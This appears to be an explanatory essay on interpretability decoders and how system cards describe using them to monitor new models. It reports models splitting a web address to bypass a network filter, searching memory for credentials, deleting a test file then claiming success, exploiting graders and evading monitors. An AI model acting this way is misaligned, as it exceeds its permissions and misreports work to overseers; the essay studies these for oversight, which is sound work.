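Suppose a target model fails to recognise 10% of dangerous requests, and its decoder also misses 10%. If their failures are independent, only 1% of them get past both. If the decoder is a copy of the target with the same gaps, both miss the same 10%, and checking one against the other catches nothing extra. A real copy probably falls somewhere in between, since training it as a decoder changes it, but its overlap with the target has to be measured.

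The problem is harder when a model conceals something, because a decoder copied from it may start with the same tendency to conceal. Training the decoder on questions with known answers might remove this tendency entirely, or only for similar questions. Li and colleagues warn that people may come to trust models' self-descriptions too much, and that a misaligned model could become better at deceiving by learning how it works. In high-stakes cases, they want other methods, such as direct experiments on the model, to confirm what it reports about itself.

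The result for Llama-3-8B suggests that a developer could compromise by building the decoder from the previous version of a model. That version would have similar activations but would not have learned anything introduced only in the latest training. It would still share the model's older blind spots. The two versions of Llama are also the same size and similar in ability, so the experiment doesn't show whether this approach would work after a large jump in capability.

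### Searching examples instead of training a decoder

HARP, the system in *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026), separates access from independence in another way. It gives an ordinary language model, GPT-4o-mini, a searchable database of the target's activations. This language model gets no training on activations and need not be related to the target.

To build the database, they ran about 3,900 documents through Gemma-2-9B and stored 26 million activations from one layer, each with the text around its token. When the agent receives a new activation *a*, it retrieves the stored activations most similar to it and reads the accompanying passages. If they share a theme, it averages the relevant activations to get a direction *u* of length 1 and removes that direction:

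*a′* = *a* − (*a·u*)*u*.

The agent then searches again with *a′*. Suppose *a* is (3, 2, 0) and the first passages are all about music, with *u* = (1, 0, 0). The remainder is (0, 2, 0), and the next search might return passages about money. If the search still returns passages about music, the direction was wrong or incomplete, and the agent tries again.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle on Gemma-2-9B models.

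| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a given concept (AUC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Detecting it among closely related texts (AUC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Naming a model's secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Naming the user's gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

HARP also covered more of the main topics when asked to list the concepts in a passage. The oracle did better on secret words, although the paper's abstract claims that HARP won on every task. The oracle's 80% isn't comparable with the 21% in the audit by Karvonen and colleagues, because the judge here also accepted related words, such as "music" for "song". The detection test somewhat favours HARP, which used the highest-scoring token in each text, while the oracle received an average over all tokens. Averaging can dilute a brief signal, as it did in Gemini's long prompts.

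HARP needed only a single search to get its score on secret words. Balasubramanian and Feizi take this as evidence that trained decoders mostly retrieve patterns from their training data. On this view, an oracle or a sparse dictionary is a compressed database that can't be extended without retraining. HARP's database is easier to extend. HARP did badly at first on summaries of bills in the US Congress because its database contained little legal text. Adding a small set of legal documents fixed the problem, but someone had to notice the gap first.

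The system needs no retraining for a new model, but it does need a new database for each model and layer. Building one means running the documents through the model again, which requires no labels and far fewer activations than the roughly one billion used to train the sparse autoencoder. The heavy computing comes later, when each question takes several calls to a language model. HARP allows up to 25 steps to list the concepts in one activation, so listing them for 10,000 activations could take 250,000 steps. An oracle or a sparse autoencoder needs much less computing for each answer.

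HARP returns the passages it found, the directions it built and a record of each step, so auditors can check its work and don't have to trust the agent as much. But HARP can find only concepts that correspond to directions or small groups of directions, and would miss a computation spread over several layers.

HARP also needs a capable agent, because the agent has to recognise what the retrieved passages have in common. GPT-4o-mini could do this for topics such as music and law. For a concept that no person or available model has, a search might return the right examples, but the agent might not see what connects them. People could then study the examples themselves, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's moves.

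## What developers do when a new model arrives

The developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to read it with. In April 2026, Anthropic dealt with this by training decoders on unfinished versions of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It described the work in a system card, a long report on a model's abilities and risks that is released with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had listed activation oracles and sparse autoencoder features among the tools Anthropic tried. The later cards give a partial record of which decoders Anthropic refitted and what it learned from them.

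### Decoders fitted to an unfinished model

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It also trained an earlier version of the model as an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in words. Its simplest tools were directions found by subtraction. For example, researchers found a direction for an emotion by subtracting the model's activations on other stories from its activations on stories about characters who felt that emotion.

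Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 describe similar work on the next two models in the table.

| Model and date of card | Main tools | Version the tools were fitted to | Version they read | Left unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Sparse autoencoder, verbalizer, directions found by subtraction | Autoencoder: a post-training snapshot. Verbalizer: an earlier version | Various early versions | Whether hidden thoughts about graders affected behaviour |
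| Mythos 5, 9 June | Probes, natural language autoencoder, sparse autoencoders | Not stated for the autoencoders | Mythos 5 during training, and a different version for the study of graders | Why measures of test awareness disagree |
| Opus 5, 24 July | Natural language autoencoder | Not stated | An earlier training snapshot | Whether the states it described affected behaviour |

For Mythos 5 and Opus 5, readers can't tell whether Anthropic refitted the natural language autoencoder or reused an earlier one. Even for Mythos Preview, a decoder fitted to one snapshot is frozen when used on a later one, and post-training changes a model far more than the light fine-tuning that often damaged Duan's probes. The three cards' accounts of this work don't report how much accuracy the decoders lost between snapshots.

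The findings may also not apply to the model customers use. Anthropic warns that the behaviours it analysed in early versions of Mythos Preview may not fully represent those of the final version.

### Reading every training transcript

Anthropic used these tools mainly to choose transcripts for people to examine. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed worrying concepts, such as deception and distress, and found dictionary features that matched them. It periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most concerning groups.

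A threshold set at the 99th percentile of calibration scores can protect against a uniform shift in scores. If an update adds 3 to every score, and the developer recomputes the calibration scores with the updated model, the threshold also rises by 3. But if the calibration set comes from the updated model's transcripts, about 1% of transcripts will exceed the threshold no matter how common the bad behaviour has become.

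For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training. An investigator built on Claude then used a natural language autoencoder to look for places where the model's internal state seemed inconsistent with its written reasoning. In one case, Mythos 5 had instructions not to access the internet directly, and a filter blocked its first attempt. It wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable. It then split the web address into fragments the filter wouldn't recognise. The autoencoder's descriptions of its activations referred to this as a trick to bypass the filter.

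Some probes led reviewers to problems the probes weren't designed to find. A probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model had copied from a reference solution and presented the result as ordinary engineering. Developers can only build a probe for a property they have already thought of. Accidental finds like this one help with that problem, but nobody can rely on them.

### A concept that the dictionary missed

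The clearest decoder failure in these cards concerns grader awareness, a model's internal representation of how its work will be scored. Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Under its instructions, most of its reward came from passing the tests, but the model never mentioned grading.

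When Anthropic ran the verbalizer on this transcript, it produced descriptions of reasoning about a grader at about 10% of the tokens, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. In the sparse dictionary, a feature for knowingly breaking rules was active, but no feature specific to graders was. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because the grader came up so often in its descriptions, and suspected that the dictionary was too small to have learned a grader feature.

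Anthropic studied awareness of being graded more systematically in a version of Mythos 5 that differed in important ways from the released model. For each coding transcript, researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's text and used the natural language autoencoder to describe their activations. Claude judged whether the descriptions mentioned a grader and used the transcript's context to decide whether the model was merely aware of being graded or was trying to exploit the grader. The exploitative kind appeared almost only in training tasks that Anthropic had classed as vulnerable to exploitation. In those tasks, both kinds of awareness became more common as training continued. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer cases.

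Because the descriptions might have been invented, the researchers also built probes. They subtracted the model's activation at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" from its activation at the end of a version that mentioned grading. Transcripts whose descriptions mentioned a grader were more closely aligned with the resulting directions. They also tried sparse autoencoders, but again could not use them to measure grader awareness. They thought the features might be missing, or that their way of interpreting features was inadequate for such a complex concept.

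Anthropic then suppressed these directions to test whether they affected behaviour. The model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, praise its own conduct or announce that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell, as expected if it had learned these habits to please the grader. The effects were mostly on presentation, and Anthropic found no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour. Making the training prompts look more like real use also reduced the habits, but it only modestly reduced measured grader awareness, so other features of the prompts must contribute to that awareness.

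This is good evidence that the model contained the information and that the dictionary, as Anthropic used it, failed to show it. Researchers noticed only because they had another decoder. But the result doesn't show that greater capability caused the failure. Anthropic didn't report whether earlier models had the same representation, or whether a larger dictionary would have found it.

Grader awareness also appeared among the main themes in Opus 5. In one task, Anthropic asked the model to audit expenses that included a receipt breaking several overlapping rules. The model wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap, while descriptions of its activations included "maybe the grader is lenient". Its final report counted the receipt twice and left out the note. For Mythos 5, grader awareness was low in transcripts from real use, which is evidence against the explanation that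 the theme recurs across models because the decoder mentions graders everywhere.

### Three measures that disagree

Anthropic also tried to measure how often its models recognise tests of their behaviour. For Mythos Preview, it applied the verbalizer to the colon before each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its next answer. In simulated audits, 7.6% of turns showed some awareness of a test, usually without mentioning it in the text, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In transcripts from real coding work, the verbalizer found such awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns. This difference is in the expected direction, but a separate probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

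For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three measures. The first combined the scores of three probes, each scaled by how much it varied in real use. The second was the share of 300 sampled tokens whose descriptions mentioned a test. For the third, researchers asked the model at the end of each transcript how likely it was that the conversation was a test.

All three measures found high rates of test awareness in the audits, but they correlated only weakly and often gave different results for the same transcripts. Anthropic suggested that test awareness may have several aspects, with each measure detecting a different one, or that the measures may be noisy or flawed. The model's own rating has a further problem, because asking for it could prompt the model to work out that it was being tested, even if it hadn't considered this earlier.

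These disagreements make it harder to compare successive models. A measure could rise because the new model recognises tests more often, or only because the decoder responds differently to its activations. Comparing the published rates for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 can't show which is true, because Anthropic sampled different tokens and used different scoring methods for the two models.

Suppressing a representation gives more direct evidence. When developers suppressed directions associated with tests and monitoring in an early version of Mythos Preview, misaligned behaviour in the audits increased moderately, mainly cooperation with misuse. The rate was still lower than for the unmodified Opus 4.6. This is reassuring, but suppression can remove only the part of test awareness that the chosen directions capture.

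### When a feature keeps its name but changes its effect

A dictionary can identify a concept correctly and still mislead auditors about what the model will do. Mythos Preview once searched a running program's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given, while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When Anthropic suppressed this feature, the model didn't consider the search and continued by ordinary means. When researchers strengthened it, the model often recognised the action as unsafe and refused. In some other cases, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour and further strengthening reduced it. Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both the risky action and its wrongness.

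The effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so researchers struggled to explain changes in behaviour by pointing to features that had become more or less active. They sometimes had more success searching the training data for key phrases or commands from an unwanted behaviour.

A decoder could fall behind a new model even if a feature's direction and name remained accurate, because the feature's effect on the model's choices could reverse. Refitting the decoder for reconstruction wouldn't reveal this change. Developers would have to repeat the experiments that strengthen and suppress features, as well as check that the features still activate on the same texts.

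### How much time a developer has

New models arrive at short intervals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May. The card for Mythos 5 followed 12 days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 came 21 days after that, and the card for Opus 5 came another 24 days later. Companies also overtake each other often. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, found that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks.

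The published training times for decoders are much shorter than this. If the 576 processor-hours for Gemma-3-27B's natural language autoencoder grew in proportion to model size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21,000, or less than a day on 1,000 processors. This estimate is rough, because training may not divide neatly among processors and a larger model may need more examples. Even so, a developer with a large computing budget could probably refit such a decoder for every major release.

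Checking the decoder's reports may take longer, because researchers have to compare them with results from other methods, run experiments on the model and review the transcripts the decoder flags. Anthropic gives much of this work to Claude, which makes the checking faster but less independent. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. If the decoder is made from the target model, and the investigator and grader from related models, all three could overlook the same problem.

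### Amodei's target and more modest aims

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, described a race between understanding models and making them more intelligent. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei hoped researchers would eventually be able to examine a model much as doctors use a brain scan, and expected this within five to ten years. He worried that very powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the tools were ready.

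Anthropic has made clear progress towards using decoders routinely. In 2026 it could run probes on every transcript for most of a model's post-training and ask another model to investigate the results. It is further from making decoders reliable, and says in the card for Mythos 5 that it doesn't treat the descriptions from natural language autoencoders as reliable readouts of the model's thoughts. Reliability is also hard to test, because nobody can calculate what share of problems a decoder finds without knowing how many it missed. Researchers know the total only for problems they planted themselves, which may be easier to find.

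Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raises the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing covert tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will have to rely more on decoders whose accuracy they can't yet establish.

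Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer nearly all of a model, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) it argued for more modest aims. It proposed choosing problems that matter for safety, measuring progress on concrete tasks and trying simple methods before complicated ones. The team's Gemini probes follow this approach, since they detect one kind of misuse and their errors can be measured.

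Anthropic's system cards support much of this case. Anthropic used simple probes for the large-scale monitoring of Mythos 5, and directions found by subtraction provided some of the best evidence about what affected the models' behaviour. These experiments didn't require a complete account of the network. The sparse dictionaries, which come closer to a general inventory of a model's concepts, failed to reveal grader awareness in two successive models.

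Simple methods work best when developers already know what to look for. The natural language autoencoder is complicated and expensive, and its descriptions can be false, but it revealed reasoning about graders that the models rarely put into words. Anthropic later built probes for grader awareness to check this finding.
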